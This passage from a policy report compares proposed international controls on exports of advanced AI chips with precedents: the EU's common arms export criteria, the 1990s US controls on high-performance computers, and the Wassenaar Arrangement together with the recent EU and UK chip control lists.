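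Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries with internationally certified AI regulation could import the best chips. It would begin with a registry of chips and random audits. Nobody yet inspects data centres for several governments at once, whereas the IAEA had decades of experience and a staff of inspectors when the United States and Saudi Arabia gave it new work. Belfield accepts that building such institutions could take decades, and that the plan would be less attractive if developers learned to train strong models with much less computing power.

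### The European Union's arms export criteria

The EU has had eight binding common criteria for arms exports since 2008, set out in Common Position 2008/944. Governments must refuse a licence if the sale would break an embargo or another international obligation, or would prolong a conflict. They must also refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the weapons for repression, serious violations of the laws of war or aggression against another country. The other criteria require them to consider their own and their allies' security, the buyer's record on terrorism and international law, the risk of diversion, and whether the buyer can afford the weapons.

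The Common Position leaves the decision on each licence to the national government, and the EU's amendments in 2019 and 2025 did not change that. Since 2019 the text has encouraged, but not required, governments to reassess licences when new information appears.

Governments applied the same criterion differently during the war in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia had led a bombing campaign since 2015. Germany, France and Britain, which was then still in the EU, all had to ask whether there was a "clear risk" that their weapons might be used in serious violations of the laws of war. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Germany stopped approving most arms exports to Saudi Arabia, while France and Britain kept approving them.

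In June 2019 Britain's Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully in answering that question, because they had not assessed whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken the laws of war in the past. The court did not decide whether the sales should go ahead. Ministers repeated the assessment, concluded that any violations were isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in July 2020. The published criterion gave campaigners grounds to challenge the government in court, but the government could still reach the same result after following the correct procedure.

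Differences between governments also affected products they made together. Britain wanted to sell Saudi Arabia more Eurofighter jets, which contain German parts, and Germany blocked the sale until January 2024. The country with the strictest reading could therefore decide for the others, much as the United States now uses its own law to control where a chip made in Taiwan may go.

The EU's licence statistics show that national practice differs, but they are a poor measure of how much. France issues licences before companies have signed contracts, so its totals far exceed its actual orders. Germany does not report deliveries of all military goods. Refusals are hard to compare because a company that expects one may never apply. Even if the figures were perfect, researchers could not use them to distinguish a lenient government from one whose companies have safer customers. To test consistency,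 they would need to compare several governments' decisions on the same buyer and the same product.

BIS is a single authority, so the United States would not have the EU's problem on its own. The problem would arise if Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea adopted American criteria and licensed exports themselves. They could all apply a threshold such as 12 million TPP in the same way, but they might disagree about whether a tenant is a military risk.

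Two EU procedures would be worth copying. A government that refuses a licence must tell the others. If another government wants to approve essentially the same sale within three years, it must first consult the one that refused, and explain its decision if it goes ahead. These procedures would stop a chip buyer rejected in one country from simply trying the next, but only if BIS shared refusals that it now keeps confidential.

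The EU also allows governments to consider their economic interests, but these must not affect how they apply the eight criteria. A similar clause would suit a chip baseline that sets minimum terms for bilateral deals. The European experience suggests that it would be hard to enforce, since a government that wants a sale can conclude that the risk is not clear.

### Controls on high-performance computers

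For American computer controls in the 1990s, by contrast, one government set the thresholds and one department applied them. In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers, according to a December 2000 GAO report. Western Europe and Japan were in tier 1, and exports to them needed no licences. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, and had a high threshold. Exports to tier 4, which included Iran and Libya, were essentially banned.

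Tier 3 was the difficult one. Its 50 countries included China and Russia, but also India and Israel. The controls measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and civilian buyers in tier 3 needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS. Military buyers needed one from 2,000. The separate military limit disappeared in August 2000, and presidents kept raising the general one:

| Date of change | Licence threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 |
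|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The table leaves out smaller steps in between. The threshold rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, which is slightly faster than the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown. The increases were uneven, with the threshold rising almost sevenfold between August 2000 and January 2002 alone.

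In 2000 the GAO called the whole system of computer controls ineffective, because engineers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster more powerful than the controls allowed in a single machine. Clusters made from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold. An Indian research centre on the US Entity List advertised that it had built one. But officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, since users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have done.

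Every exporter faced the same test, but it relied on a flawed measure, MTOPS. Experts in government and industry told GAO that MTOPS was outdated because it did not account for clustering or new processor designs. A Commerce advisory committee examined three other measures, but none would have solved the clustering problem.

GAO also criticised the reasons given for the increases. Under a 1997 law, the president had to tell Congress whether other countries could supply similar computers, what military uses the computers might have, and how those uses would affect American security. The 2000 reports covered only some military uses and did not connect them to specific security effects. Officials had justified an earlier increase by calling such computers "widely available" and their export "uncontrollable", though no law or regulation defined either term. GAO found the case for the January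 2001 increase inadequate, and in 2002 it asked for more thorough analysis of the next one.

Congress had required an explanation for raising the threshold, but a poor explanation did not stop the increase. GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts to find a better approach. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already reviewing the matter, but they provided no documents about the reviews when GAO asked for them. For chips, review dates alone would probably produce more reports like those of 2000. A common standard could also make an increase expire after a year if an independent body found the evidence too weak.

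BIS has learned from the clustering problem, as its rules on linked data centres and performance density show. Supply is also more concentrated. In 2000 anyone could build a cluster from ordinary computers sold around the world, but a company that wants 10,000 top AI chips today has very few places to buy them. Chip controls can therefore work better than the old computer controls did, at least until less advanced chips or better software can do the same job.

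The 1997 law also required exporters to notify Commerce before they shipped certain computers to countries of concern. If the Departments of Defense, Energy or State objected in writing within ten days, the sale needed a licence; otherwise it could proceed. BIS could use the same procedure for small chip orders that would otherwise get automatic permission. A Brazilian university would wait ten days for its 64 GPUs, and an intelligence agency that recognised a front company would have a chance to raise concerns. This would help only if someone at each department read the notices.

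### What chip-producing governments have agreed

The natural place to agree on a common control would be the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that maintains shared lists of arms and dual-use goods. Its members adopt changes to the lists by consensus and then put them into their own laws. The members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany, but also Russia. China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not members.

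The group has announced no control on advanced AI chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to the entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment, among others, but none for AI chips. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026 under a South Korean chair. A proposal on AI chips would need the consent of Russia, one of the countries that the American controls are meant to keep from getting such chips.

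The shared lists do contain two older entries that sound relevant. One covers "neural network integrated circuits", but governments have since written separate entries, which suggests they did not think it covered ordinary GPUs. The other covers computers. Its performance measure, which replaced MTOPS, counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. AI chips get most of their speed from calculations on much shorter numbers, so the measure is a poor guide to their computing power.

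#### The European and British lists

Because of the deadlock, some Wassenaar members have adopted similar controls outside the group. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more to the EU's control list in November 2025. According to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, the EU acted because Wassenaar could not agree on these items. The regulation's reference to commitments that EU countries accepted "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement" could suggest that the whole group had agreed. Britain is replacing its national entries with ones that match the EU's.

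The EU calculates TPP in the same way as BIS but sets a higher threshold, so a chip with a TPP of 5,000 is above the main American threshold of 4,800 but below the European one. The EU entry also has no density test, so it does not cover small chips that BIS controls. Nvidia's H20 is below both TPP thresholds. The difference is unimportant for the chips that matter most, because an H100's TPP is more than twice either threshold.

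The regulation appears to contain a copying error. It illustrates its limit of 6,000 with a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, the American threshold. The correct figure would be 375 trillion. A company whose chip scores between 4,800 and 6,000 could reasonably ask its national authority which limit applies.

The EU changed its list again on 20 November 2026, a day after the American rule on remote access took effect. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), from a company that sells export control software, reports that the update expanded the entry for integrated circuits and added more chip-making equipment.

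These lists bring the governments closer to agreeing on which chips to control, but not on who may have them. The EU entry contains no test for a buyer's ultimate parent, its tenants or the security of its server rooms. Exporters apply to national authorities, as they do for arms, so 27 governments could judge the same data centre differently.

Taiwan makes most of the chips but is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It controls exports under its own law, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chip maker SMIC to its list of restricted companies. The United States has managed without a wider agreement because its foreign direct product rule already covers chips made in Taiwan with American tools. But Washington still depends on other governments for inspections and customs records, and so far it has asked for their help one country at a time.
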